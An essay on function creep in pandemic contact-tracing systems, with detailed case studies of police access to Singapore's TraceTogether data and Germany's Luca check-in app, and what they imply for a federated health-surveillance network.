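# Function creep in pandemic contact tracing, and what it implies for a federated health-surveillance network

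## What function creep is, and how it can be recognised

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one that justified its introduction, without a new and open decision to allow it. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the example of an employer who installs badge readers to control who enters the site, and whose managers later use the logs to check attendance. The COVID-19 pandemic made the term much more widely known. From 2020, governments asked people to let their phones record whom they had been near and which cafés they had visited, on the understanding that the records would serve public health. In several countries, police or security services then used the records or the tools for their own work, while other governments kept their word.

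The same worry applies to a federated health network, which a government or company might build from phones, wearables and hospital servers to spot outbreaks early without collecting anyone's raw health data. A coordinator, perhaps a public health agency, sends every device the same task, such as checking whether the owner's temperature and resting heart rate have been above their usual level this week. Each device does the calculation on data it already holds and sends back only the result or, if the network is training a predictive model, an adjustment to that model. The coordinator combines the replies and can see, for example, that one district has far more feverish people than it had last week. Cryptography can let the coordinator see the total without seeing individual replies, and random noise can limit what the total reveals about any one person.

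Critics answer that people heard similar assurances about contact tracing. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what went wrong in contact tracing, which is hard to discuss when people use "function creep" and "mass surveillance" interchangeably.

### Creep and open change

Hundreds of publications a year use the term function creep, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops, a legal scholar, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". A system's proper activity is what it is meant to do. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does, as when a tracing app starts supplying evidence for murder trials rather than just adding a second virus. Koops distinguishes creep from ordinary innovation by whether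 the people responsible fail to acknowledge that the change needs discussion.

A workable test is to compare the purpose the public was told at launch with the present use. If the two differ, the change is function creep unless it was publicly approved, before the new use began, by a body that could have refused. Suppose a health ministry wants to use tracing records to plan hospital beds. If it publishes a bill, parliament debates and passes it, and users get a chance to delete their data first, the change of purpose is not function creep, though some people may dislike it. If the ministry's analysts simply start running the queries and the public finds out a year later, the change is function creep.

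Lawful use of data can still be function creep. Police in most countries can serve a production order, a legal demand that someone hand over data, under general powers that legislators wrote long before anyone thought of a tracing app. Such an order may be valid and still put the data to a use that nobody openly decided on. If a government legislates for police access only after the press has exposed it, the continuing access is based on an open decision, but the original access was still function creep.

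The definition does not cover surveillance powers whose purpose stays much the same while the protections around them weaken, a pattern Naarttijärvi (2022) describes in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*. Typically a new power starts out with strict limits, meant to keep it proportionate and legally certain, and later someone argues that the power works badly because of those limits. A federated health network would be open to this, because noise that protects individuals also makes small outbreaks harder to see. An agency could ask for less noise without changing its stated purpose.

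Kornweitz has a more basic objection. Definitions like Koops's treat creep as a departure from how a system normally works, but Kornweitz thinks reuse is normal, because the makers of such systems build them to be adaptable. On this view it is naive to expect designers to fix a system's uses in advance. Koops's remedy, to review a system regularly and then justify or soften whatever has changed, also assumes that well-meaning people are in control. One of Kornweitz's examples involves no new processing. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for suppliers of data to the Americans. The Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data, but the workers were in danger anyway.

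The term is still useful despite this objection, because people can tell an announced purpose from an unannounced one. But if reuse is normal, even a sincere statement of purpose is weak evidence of how a system will later be used. When a system is being set up, it is more important to ask who could repurpose it and what obstacles they would face.

### Purpose limitation

European law has a rule aimed at function creep, called purpose limitation. It appears in Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

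Purpose limitation allows some new uses of personal data. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organisation can use data for a new purpose if the person consents, or if a law authorises the use and is a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society to safeguard one of a list of public objectives, which includes fighting crime. Otherwise, the organisation has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, considering factors such as the link between the two and its own relationship with the people concerned. Function creep can therefore be lawful, and detectives can obtain health data without anyone breaching purpose limitation.

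European regulators tried to close this gap for tracing apps. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, wrote that pandemic technology should "empower, rather than to control, stigmatise, or repress individuals". The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *EDPB weighs in on use of location data in contact tracing apps*, reproduces the advice that an app's purposes should be specific enough to exclude unrelated uses, such as commercial or law-enforcement uses. But guidelines interpret the law, and they cannot overrule a statute that gives police access to the data.

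Others in 2020 had less faith in stated purposes, and the drift of the next two years did not surprise people who had thought about the risk. According to *COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Mobile Apps* (2020), a developer's promise to delete data is not enough, and users should be able to see exactly what an app has stored and confirm that it is gone after the incubation period of 14 to 37 days.

### Mass monitoring

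Mass monitoring is the continuing collection or analysis of data on individuals across a population, without suspicion of any one of them. Privacy International's *Mass surveillance* gives a similar definition, contrasting it with surveillance limited to people reasonably suspected of wrongdoing.

Function creep and mass monitoring can each occur without the other. If police obtain one suspect's tracing record to check an alibi, that is function creep, because the use is new and nobody agreed to it. It is not mass monitoring, because it concerns one person on one occasion and is based on a suspicion. If a parliament voted openly for a permanent register of everyone's movements, that would be mass monitoring without function creep.

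Some cases fall between the two. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, an Associated Press investigation by Burke, Federman and colleagues, reported that after a gang leader was killed at a speedway in Perth, police obtained the names, phone numbers and arrival times of 2,439 people who had checked in at the track. Hardly any of them can have been suspects, so the request was closer to mass monitoring than an alibi check is, but it still concerned one evening and one crime. The practice would become mass monitoring if police received such lists routinely.

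The line is also harder to draw than the definition suggests. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, points out that an agency can collect and filter data first and define its target afterwards. By the time anyone looks at a name, that person is under suspicion, but everyone's data has been through the filter. A federated health network raises a similar difficulty, because every device would analyse its owner continuously while the coordinator saw only totals. Much depends on whether anyone could obtain a result about one identifiable person.

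Privacy International goes further and says that no safeguard can guarantee that a mass surveillance system will never be used for new purposes. Taken literally, that is hard to dispute, and the same is true of most institutions. But it leaves open whether some safeguards make reuse much rarer or harder than others do.

### Two people in a restaurant

Contact tracing means finding and warning people who were near an infected person. Suppose Ines and Paul, who have never met, eat at neighbouring tables on a Friday, and Ines tests positive on Monday.

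A human tracer phones Ines and asks whom she has been near. She can name her friend but not Paul. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara, 2020) lists such gaps as one of two drawbacks of interviews. The other is that tracers may need days to reach everyone on the list.

A check-in system uses a register instead of relying on Ines's memory. Both diners scan a QR code at the door, and in most systems a database stores their names, phone numbers and arrival times. On Monday, health officials look up everyone who was there on Friday evening and call Paul and the other forty guests.

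A Bluetooth app is meant to produce a shorter list. Each phone broadcasts a random code that changes every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the codes it receives from phones that stay within a metre or two for long enough. In a centralised design, Ines's phone now uploads the codes it *received*. The authority can turn those codes back into phone numbers, so it finds Paul's and rings him. In a decentralised design, her phone uploads the codes it *sent*. Paul's phone regularly downloads the codes of infected people, finds a match in its own memory and shows him a warning. No official knows that Paul was there unless he comes forward. This decentralised design is called exposure notification. Both designs need a central server, as Hoepman (2021) notes in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, but they differ in where the matching takes place.

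The designs differ in accuracy as well as privacy. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite a restaurant outbreak in which droplets travelled through an air duct and infected some people who had not been sitting near the source. If Paul had been at the far end of the room, Bluetooth would have missed him, but the register would have recorded him. The register's breadth also makes it attractive to a detective. If someone were stabbed at the same restaurant, a check-in database would give police a list of everyone present. A centralised Bluetooth system would give them whatever contacts the server holds or can decode. In a decentralised system, investigators would have to go from phone to phone because there is no central list to request.

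In Hong Kong, the official check-in app, LeaveHomeSafe, kept each person's visits on their own phone unless they tested positive. Kwan (2022), in *Enforcement of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Apps*, nevertheless collected press reports that police had consulted app records after an assault in 2021 and a shooting in 2022. In a third case, police found a defendant on bail in a park after his curfew, and he told the court he had lost track of time after dinner with friends. The magistrate demanded his app records, he could not produce them, and the court refused bail. Keeping data on the phone made wholesale collection difficult, but it did not protect someone the authorities were already dealing with. Hong Kong also lacked a rule like the one Kwan describes in Australia's COVIDSafe legislation, which limited the lawful uses of the app's data.

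### Four kinds of drift

In one form of function creep, investigators obtain stored records. The Perth request was of this kind, as were most of the cases that drew attention in 2020 and 2021. Investigators can do this only if records about identifiable people are stored and there is a legal route to them, so prompt deletion helps a good deal to prevent it, as does a statute that bars police from the data.

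Deleting old records does little to stop a tracking tool from being used on new targets. Burke and colleagues describe how Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, used phone-tracking technology in the pandemic response that it had previously used against militants. In 2021 it used the same technology to send threatening messages to people it suspected of violence around a Jerusalem mosque, some of whom only lived or worked nearby. The tracking capability carried over from one use to the next. In a federated health network, the corresponding capability is the power to send devices a new task.

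The list of permitted purposes may also grow through additions that each look reasonable. Documents that Burke and colleagues obtained from an immigrant rights group show that US officials considered during the pandemic whether to bring in identifiable patient data, including mental health and substance use records from shelters, jails and schools. A spokesman for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the platform the agency now runs uses no such individual-level information. Such growth is function creep only when it happens without an open decision. In England, by contrast, a health-research platform announced that it was widening its uses.

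Finally, officials may use a health verdict to restrict people. China's health codes turned green, yellow or red according to a person's supposed infection risk, and a red code could confine its holder. In 2022, according to a government inquiry that Burke and colleagues cite, officials in Henan province gave red codes to 1,317 people, many of whom had planned to protest over frozen bank deposits. Police did not need to read anyone's medical file, because the colour on the screen was enough. Keeping raw data on the device does not prevent this, since a watch could store every reading itself and still display "probably infectious" to a guard at a station gate.

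### Eight cases, and what stays hidden

Eight cases have enough of a public record to compare. Six are pandemic tracing systems or groups of systems: those of Singapore, Germany, Australia, Israel and China, and the exposure notification system that Apple and Google built into their phones. The other two are a recent transfer of American health records to immigration enforcement and the English research platform. The eight cases vary in design and legal protection, and some of the systems were used only for their intended purpose. Including those systems makes it possible to distinguish safeguards that worked from safeguards that were merely present.

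The known cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often abuse occurs. A case becomes known when a court, a regulator, an official or a reporter reveals it. The Associated Press team spent more than a year on interviews and thousands of documents. Kwan had to search newspaper archives because the Hong Kong government published no enforcement figures, and some of the news outlets had shut down by then. Australians know that their intelligence agencies "incidentally" collected data from the national tracing app only because an inspector-general reported it.

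Nobody can count undisclosed use, and the gap between reported and actual use is probably widest where oversight is weakest. A country with many known incidents may just have better oversight than a country with none. A lack of reports is stronger evidence that no misuse occurred when the system's design leaves little data to obtain. If no authority ever held a list of who met whom, the absence of any report that police obtained one is fairly good evidence that they did not.

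## Singapore: TraceTogether and the police

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, the first national Bluetooth tracing system. Its engineers took privacy seriously and published the code so that outsiders could check it. Police nevertheless asked for its data while investigating a murder committed that May. The minister in charge promised in June that the data would be used only for contact tracing, and learned of the police request in October. The case is unusually well documented because ministers then had to explain themselves in parliament.

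### From registration to phone call

TraceTogether ran on BlueTrace, a protocol (a set of rules for how devices exchange and store codes) that Singapore's Government Technology Agency also offered to other countries. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps, which are easiest to follow using the example of Ines and Paul, the two strangers in the restaurant.

When Ines installs the app, she registers her phone number. The health ministry's server assigns her a random user number and stores the two together. It then generates temporary identifiers for her, each containing her user number, a start time and an expiry time, encrypted with a key that only the ministry holds. Each identifier lasts 15 minutes, so a stranger with a Bluetooth receiver sees a new string of characters every 15 minutes and cannot follow her around. Her phone fetches the identifiers in batches so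 that it does not run out when it is offline.

When two TraceTogether users met, their phones swapped identifiers and recorded the phone model and signal strength. The model mattered because some phones transmitted a thousand times more strongly than others. Each phone stored the encounter in its own log and deleted it after 25 days. People without a smartphone could carry a token, a small Bluetooth device with no GPS or internet connection, that did the same job. According to Quek's *TraceTogether Token Technical Write-up*, a token saved at most the 30 strongest signals from every five minutes.

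If Ines tests positive, a contact tracer asks for her log and gives her a PIN that authorises the upload. The ministry decrypts the identifiers, looks up the matching phone numbers and discards encounters that were too brief or too distant. A tracer then rings Paul. If Paul has since left the programme, the ministry has deleted his number and can't use the identifier in Ines's log to reach him.

BlueTrace was therefore a centralised design in which the phones did only the logging. Bay and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a human tracer to judge each case, since a short meeting in an unventilated room can be riskier than the signal data suggest. They also thought that any design would need a health authority to vouch for positive tests, to stop people from raising false alarms. Australia accepted the same trade-off when it built COVIDSafe on BlueTrace, according to *A Survey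 of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020).

### What local storage could not stop

Bay and colleagues correctly wrote that the software let the health authority see a log only when an infected person chose to share it. However, under section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, an officer who considers data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation can issue a production order requiring anyone with access to them to hand over a copy. The section did not exempt health data.

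Such an order did not need a central database. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital programme, the Smart Nation Initiative, told parliament that police would require a person involved in an investigation to produce the phone or token itself. The log on the device was encrypted, but the health ministry, part of the same government as the police, held the key.

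One order could also expose many people. If a detective obtained Ines's phone, the ministry could convert up to 25 days of identifiers into phone numbers, including Paul's, even though nobody had served an order on Paul. Under Apple and Google's design, no authority holds a key that could do this. As in Hong Kong, local storage made wholesale collection harder but did little to protect a person whom police had already singled out. In Singapore, it also did little to protect the people that person had met.

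Police could get data in two other ways. Once an infected user had uploaded a log, the ministry kept it on a government server for as long as that cluster of infections remained active. SafeEntry, the national check-in system, kept its own records. Gerald Giam, a member of parliament for the opposition Workers' Party, pointed out in *TraceTogether and police investigations* (2021) that police could obtain those records too.

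The engineers had thought mostly about threats other than the police. The security section of the BlueTrace paper deals with strangers who might rebroadcast a phone's identifiers and with flaws in Bluetooth, and the paper recommends that governments seek their own legal advice. Balakrishnan later said that neither he nor his engineers had thought of police use.

### The promise and the correction

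When Balakrishnan announced the token on 8 June 2020, he told reporters that the data were "only used for contact tracing" and that there was no "big, giant centralised database" (Lay, 2020, *Wearable TraceTogether tokens have no internet connectivity, to be distributed mid-June 2020*). The app's privacy statement gave the same assurance.

On 10 May, four weeks before the June promise, a man murdered a jogger he had never met, stabbing him in the street. Police arrested a suspect six days later. In *Man Arrested For Murder At Punggol Field Road* (2020), the Singapore Police Force credited CCTV footage, enquiries on the ground and information from the public. At some point investigators also asked for TraceTogether data. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021), which runs the police, said they got nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app. An opposition MP had asked when police first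 obtained data, and the ministry gave the date of the murder instead of the date of the request. The request may well have come before the June promise.

Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, reported Balakrishnan's account of what followed. In late October a member of the public asked him whether he was certain that police could not use the data in murder cases. He had his staff check, and they told him that the Code applied and that police had already made one request. Cabinet colleagues then discussed whether to exempt tracing data from the Code. In early December Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, filed a question on the subject, and the government answered it on 4 January 2021.

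Enrolment rose steeply during those two months. The government had tied the next stage of reopening to 70% of the population joining. Enrolment was around 50% in early December and reportedly passed 70% on 21 December, according to Singh (2021), *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*. Pritam Singh, the Leader of the Opposition, told parliament that some people suspected the government of holding the information back until it had reached the target. He did not endorse the suspicion, and by Balakrishnan's account the cabinet had not made up its mind. But his account also confirms that people were signing up on an assurance that the government knew to be wrong. In a November 2020 survey cited in CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, 68% of Singaporeans had high confidence that the government would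 use the data only for contact tracing.

Desmond Tan, a junior minister for home affairs, told parliament in reply to de Souza that police could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Giam, who had screenshots, found that the privacy statement still carried the old promise at 12.25 that day and that it later had a new exception for criminal investigations. Two days later officials also reworded the June announcement of the token, though the *Factsheet* (2020) on the website of the digital development ministry (MDDI) has a note at the foot that acknowledges the change.

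On 5 January Balakrishnan said that he had "not thought of" the Code when he made his promise. About 78% of residents, some 4.2 million people, were then in the programme. K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said that police would use the data only for very serious offences, but conceded that this was at their discretion and not required by law. On 8 January the government wrote "We acknowledge our error" in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), which announced a law to make the ministers' new assurance legally binding.

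### Part 11 of the COVID-19 Act

The government introduced the law on 1 February 2021 as an urgent bill, and parliament passed it the next day. It added a Part 11 to the COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act, covering TraceTogether, SafeEntry and a compatible private system called BluePass. The text in the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) starts from a general ban: public agencies may use personal tracing data only for contact tracing. Police may order people to produce the data, or seize them, only when they are investigating or prosecuting a serious offence. There are seven categories:

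- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where there is reason to think the fugitive will cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

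These limits override every other statute, including section 20. A person may lawfully refuse an order that falls outside the seven categories. An official, contractor or police officer who uses the data for any other purpose faces a fine of up to S$20,000 (the maximum was previously S$5,000), two years in prison or both. Only parliament can amend the list of offences. Once the minister declares that a tracing system is no longer needed, its administrator must stop collecting data and delete what it holds as soon as reasonably practicable.

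The protection covers only data that identify someone. Officials could therefore turn the records into statistics and use those for other purposes. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) mentions research and checks on how well safety rules were working in businesses. A federated health network would produce mostly statistics, which a law on the Singaporean model would leave unregulated.

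Some of the safeguards the Ministry of Home Affairs described to parliament were administrative and not in the bill. An inspector or more senior officer would have to make each request, although the Code allows a sergeant to do so, and the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it. Sylvia Lim, a Workers' Party member, asked who would decide whether a crime fell within the list, and noted that the words "such as rape" made the sexual assault category open-ended. The ministry replied that it would read the category as covering only rape and sexual assault by penetration. That reading was narrower than the bill's wording and depended on officials keeping their word, as had the earlier assurances that led to the controversy.

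### Should detectives go without the data?

The ministers first argued for consistency. Balakrishnan said that phone and bank records are also sensitive and may be protected by specific privacy laws, yet police can still obtain them under the Code. On this view, exempting tracing data would be inconsistent. The ministers also cited hard cases. Balakrishnan asked who would refuse if the parents of a kidnapped child found the child's token and begged police to unlock it. The Ministry of Home Affairs imagined a terrorist attack in which a log might identify the other plotters before they struck again. In The Online Citizen's *TraceTogether data may be produced in court if relevant to case* (2021), Shanmugam asked how a murder victim's family would react if police left the victim's token unread, and thought someone might even take the police to court for it.

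These are serious arguments, and the kidnapping example is the hardest to answer because the family consents and time is short. The opposition replied mostly that police access could harm the pandemic response. Singh said that police already had cameras, seized phones, witnesses and forensic evidence, and that convenience was a poor reason to put the response at risk. Lim expected the data to be patchy, since people switch off Bluetooth and leave tokens at home. Another member had said that access was worth it if it solved even one serious crime. Giam asked in response whether it would be worth it if one cluster went undetected because a few people had switched off the app.

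Jonathan Kok, a lawyer interviewed in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data* (Tarabay, 2021), thought a record of encounters would be circumstantial evidence at best. The Punggol case supports his view, although it is only one case. The killer was a stranger without the app, and police found him through camera footage.

Neither side had good evidence on whether access would drive users away. Mothership reports that in the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data while 390,000 joined. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports 4,923,054 users by 30 April 2021, about 92% of everyone over the age of six, and 1,155 deregistrations. These figures don't show that the public was indifferent, because leaving was difficult or impossible. The government was making TraceTogether a condition of entry to workplaces, schools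 and other venues, and migrant workers had had no choice since May 2020. The easier way to protest was to stay enrolled and pause the app, which a count of deregistrations misses.

The Progress Singapore Party opposed the bill, and its member Leong Mun Wai urged the government to "keep to its original promise" (Fan, 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*). Singh said that he too would have preferred to limit the data to contact tracing, but the Workers' Party voted for the bill because section 20 was much wider without it. On the day the list became law, several members asked the government to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people, and the ministry declined.

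### Legalised or contained

Critics could fairly say that the Act legalised function creep. In June 2020 the public had heard that police would not use the data at all, but by February 2021 the law allowed them to use it in seven kinds of case. The Act also covered data that people had generated under the earlier promise. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch told Tarabay that Singapore was signalling to other governments that they could do the same.

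The Workers' Party compared the Act with the existing law, and by that measure the Act restricted the police. Before February 2021, police could demand the data for any offence, because the June promise had never bound them. Afterwards, they could demand it only for a short list of offences, with criminal penalties for going beyond that list.

The second reading is closer to the truth. If function creep means a new use without a prior open decision, the 2020 request was function creep, even though it yielded nothing useful, and police use under the Act would not have been. The large qualification is that the cabinet had considered a full exemption, which Australia had already enacted for its own app, and chose a partial one. Later events suggest that a full exemption would have hindered detectives very little. Shanmugam (2022) stated in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether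 Data* that the 2020 request was still the only one. Police had gone more than a year without asking for the data in any serious case, although nearly the whole population was enrolled.

That figure comes from the ministry that runs the police. Singh had proposed an ombudsman or neutral commissioner, but the government assigned investigations of misuse to officials whom a senior minister would appoint. The figure also covers only TraceTogether. Giam had asked how often police had used SafeEntry, and for which offences, but the ministry's reply in the debate gave no SafeEntry number. That number would be the most useful to have, because check-in records are more tempting to a detective.

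Giam had worried that the minister could justify never ending the programme, because the disease might never quite disappear and the Act set no end date. The systems lay idle for about a year before the government declared them unnecessary after 5 January 2024. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that officials had deleted all the personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, except the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case a court needs it for a later challenge to the conviction or sentence.

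Keeping the data has a respectable reason and may help a defendant, but it is at odds with what ministers had told parliament. Shanmugam had said that police would delete data of no particular use, and Balakrishnan that they would delete investigation data once court proceedings were over. It is also unclear what the police are keeping, since the suspect had no app and the request produced nothing useful. The data may have come from the victim or a witness. The Act did not require police to delete the data, because the duty to delete covered only the tracing systems and copies that agencies had used for contact tracing, not police files.

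Parliament has since repealed Part 11. Ong (2024), in *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, explained that it had no further purpose once the data was deleted, and that a future pandemic might need different tools and assurances, for which the government would return to parliament to legislate "if necessary". The amending Act came into force on 9 April 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Infectious Diseases Act 1976 in force* (2024). Section 20 remains, so unless parliament acts again, the next Singaporean health app will start under the same police power that TraceTogether did in March 2020, although the cabinet is now aware of the issue.

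## Germany: the Luca check-in app in Mainz

German law barred police from reading contact-tracing data, whereas Singapore's law allowed it while a minister was promising the public that police would not. The Luca check-in app also encrypted its guest lists so that no single organisation could read them. Police in Mainz, the capital of Rhineland-Palatinate, still obtained one of those lists in late 2021 while looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a pub.

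### Two layers of encryption

In spring 2021 German states wanted restaurants, shops and venues to record their guests' identities, which businesses had until then done on paper. Luca, an app developed by the software firm neXenio, offered a digital alternative. A second company, culture4life, marketed it, and the rapper Smudo, who held a stake in culture4life, promoted it. Galaski reports in *Why Was Germany's Covid Contact Tracing App Barely Used by Health Authorities?* that 13 of the 16 states had bought licences by September 2021, for more than €21 million in total. The Luca team counted over 40 million registered users.

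Suppose the restaurant where Ines and Paul ate used Luca. They each enter a name, address and phone number when they first use the app, and scan the restaurant's QR code at the door. Paul's phone encrypts his contact details with a key from the health authority, and the check-in adds a second layer of encryption with the restaurant's key. The encrypted details go to Luca's central server. The company holds neither key, so it can't read Paul's name. The restaurant can remove the outer layer, but the details are still encrypted with the health authority's key.

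When Ines tests positive, she can give the health office a list of the places she visited in the previous 14 days. The office asks the restaurant for the records of everyone who was there at the same time. The restaurant removes its layer of encryption, the health office removes the other, and an official can then call Paul. Germany's official tracing app, the Corona-Warn-App, sent warnings directly to phones and kept no such register.

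In a one-page leaflet, luca promised that data would be decrypted only in the event of an infection, and that users would be told directly when a health office had accessed their data. *FAQ luca-App* (Hagendorf, 2021) repeated the first promise to sports clubs in Hesse, using information from the state government.

### The warnings of 2021

Researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, examined Luca's design that spring. Their main finding, as Galaski summarises it, was that each check-in also sent the server unencrypted details such as the phone's IP address. An intruder could use these to work out who was behind a user ID and where that person had been over the past two weeks. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the operators could watch every check-in in real time, including those users had marked as private.

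Other flaws came from careless engineering. States had bought hundreds of thousands of key fobs for people without smartphones, each printed with a QR code that never changed. Bianca Kastl and Tobias Ravenstein showed that anyone who scanned a fob's code could see where its owner had checked in. Luca also did not verify phone numbers properly, so someone could create fake guests in bulk and check them in anywhere.

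A third flaw was that a user could type a fragment of code in place of a name, and the code might run when a health office opened the guest list in Excel, with the risk of stolen data or ransomware. Encryption made this harder to catch because the server could not read the entries to screen them (luca, 2021). The company responded by restricting which characters could appear in the exported list.

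The criticism most relevant to Mainz came from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities in March 2021. All the health offices held the same decryption keys, so a single leak or misuse could expose a great deal of data. The conference also thought that venue operators would struggle to tell whether a request was genuine and could be tricked into decrypting data without good reason. It asked the company to examine whether a decentralised design could do the same job. According to Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro's *Kugelmann fordert Wahlfreiheit für Gäste von Restaurants und Besucherinnen von Kulturevents*, the conference considered the basic concept sound but in need of further technical safeguards.

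More than 70 security researchers signed an open letter urging states not to buy or use Luca. They argued that it failed on purpose limitation, transparency, voluntariness and risk assessment. Voluntariness was a real issue because Mecklenburg-Vorpommern had written the app into its infection rules. In May 2021 someone used Rhineland-Palatinate's transparency law to ask the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz (2021), the state premier's office, why it was keeping Luca despite the letter. Rhineland-Palatinate kept its contract until 2022.

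### A ban without exceptions

Police were interested in guest lists before Luca. In *Luca-App*, a collection of expert comments from the Science Media Center, one expert recalled that Bavarian police, among others, had used paper lists in summer 2020 for investigations unrelated to the pandemic. The authorities had not precisely explained their legal basis. The expert thought Luca's data might be used the same way.

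At that point the lists rested on the states' own regulations. In November 2020 a new section 28a of the federal Infection Protection Act took effect. Its fourth paragraph allowed guests' contact data to be used only for tracing infections, with no exception for serious crime. Rhineland-Palatinate repeated the ban in its own COVID regulation. Section 160(4) of the code of criminal procedure bars investigators from any step that conflicts with a special statutory rule on how data may be used, so the ban took precedence over their general power to demand data. By contrast, Singapore's police kept their general power to demand tracing data until February 2021, and police in Western Australia could lawfully order check-in records.

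The ban came within months of the Bavarian cases and covered what the police there had done, though legislators may or may not have had those cases in mind. It did not apply to older lists. After someone threatened a witness in a Koblenz courthouse in October 2020, investigators seized the contact data on 24 November under a judge's order. Prosecutors later treated the seizure as lawful, partly because the data dated from before the ban.

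### The request in Mainz

On the night of 29 November 2021, a 39-year-old man suffered severe head injuries outside a pub in Mainz. Murphy reports in *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* that he had fallen while leaving and died a few days later. Police opened an investigation and wanted to speak to people who had been inside.

The fullest official account is in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), the annual report of the state's data protection commissioner. With the agreement of the Mainz prosecutors, detectives asked the health office of the Mainz-Bingen district for the Luca list of guests who had been in the pub at the time. The office gave them a password-protected Excel file with the details of 48 people, and the detectives then contacted some of them. Meanwhile, officers went to the pub and, again with the prosecutors' consent,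 secured copies of the 21 contact forms that guests had filled in that evening.

Most press reports gave a different number from the commissioner's annual report. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reported that police had contacted 21 potential witnesses using data from Luca. The commissioner had said the same on 11 January 2022, in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). The annual report is better evidence because the commissioner wrote it after investigating. The early accounts probably confused the app's list with the paper forms, but the commissioner never explained the discrepancy, so the number of people detectives actually contacted is uncertain.

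It is also unclear how the health office got the list out of Luca. Murphy, citing unnamed reports, wrote that the office had simulated an infection at the pub at the police's request, and that guests had then received a notice that their data had been accessed. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) repeated the claim with the word "apparently". Neither of the commissioner's accounts mentions a simulated infection. In January the commissioner said only that the health office had asked the app's operator for the data and received it. Culture4life said it had known nothing about the incident. The two statements could both be true if the server answered the office's request automatically.

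The claim of a simulated infection remains unconfirmed. It matters for judging the officials, since inventing a patient would be worse than misusing an ordinary request, but it matters less for judging the system. In either case, police were looking for witnesses to a fall, and Luca released a guest list to an office that was not tracing an infection.

The pub's role is equally unclear. Luca was designed so that the health office could not read the names unless the pub first removed its own layer of encryption. The commissioner does not report what anyone told the landlord. The landlord may have helped the police knowingly, or may have thought the request was routine, as the data protection conference had feared.

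### Three verdicts on one request

When the story broke in January 2022, the Mainz prosecutors conceded there had been "no legal basis" for the request. According to The Local's *German police under fire for using tracing app to find witnesses*, they apologised to the people concerned and promised not to use the data further. Dieter Kugelmann, the data protection commissioner, opened proceedings. He found it worrying that the prosecutors and the health office either had not known the law, which had changed more than a year earlier, or had ignored it. Some politicians urged people to delete the app, which Smudo called irresponsible during a pandemic.

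Within three months the prosecution service reversed its position. The chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, reviewed the file and concluded that the access was lawful. Herbert Mertin, the state's justice minister, reported this to parliament in a letter published by the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022). He offered to explain the reasoning only in a confidential session, because the investigation into the death was still open and the matter raised disciplinary questions.

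The same letter covers four other cases in which investigators used paper contact lists from after the ban. Two were attempted killings in Trier, one in a bar and one connected with an illegal car race, and the third was a suspected gang theft in Neuwied. The Koblenz office approved the use of the lists in these three cases, reasoning that the crimes were serious and that the state's interest in solving them outweighed the guests' interest in privacy. In the fourth, a customer had sexually insulted a waitress in a Mainz sports bar, and police identified him from the form he had filled in. Prosecutors dropped that case because they considered the data unusable, and the Koblenz office agreed.

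This weighing by prosecutors is hard to reconcile with a statute that forbids every other use. The result resembled Singapore's exception for serious crime, but Singapore's parliament voted on a list of offences, which does not include gang theft, whereas in Rhineland-Palatinate the exception came from the office whose staff wanted the data. The minister saw no need for further action, and pointed out that courts could rule on individual cases and that the federal parliament could amend the Act.

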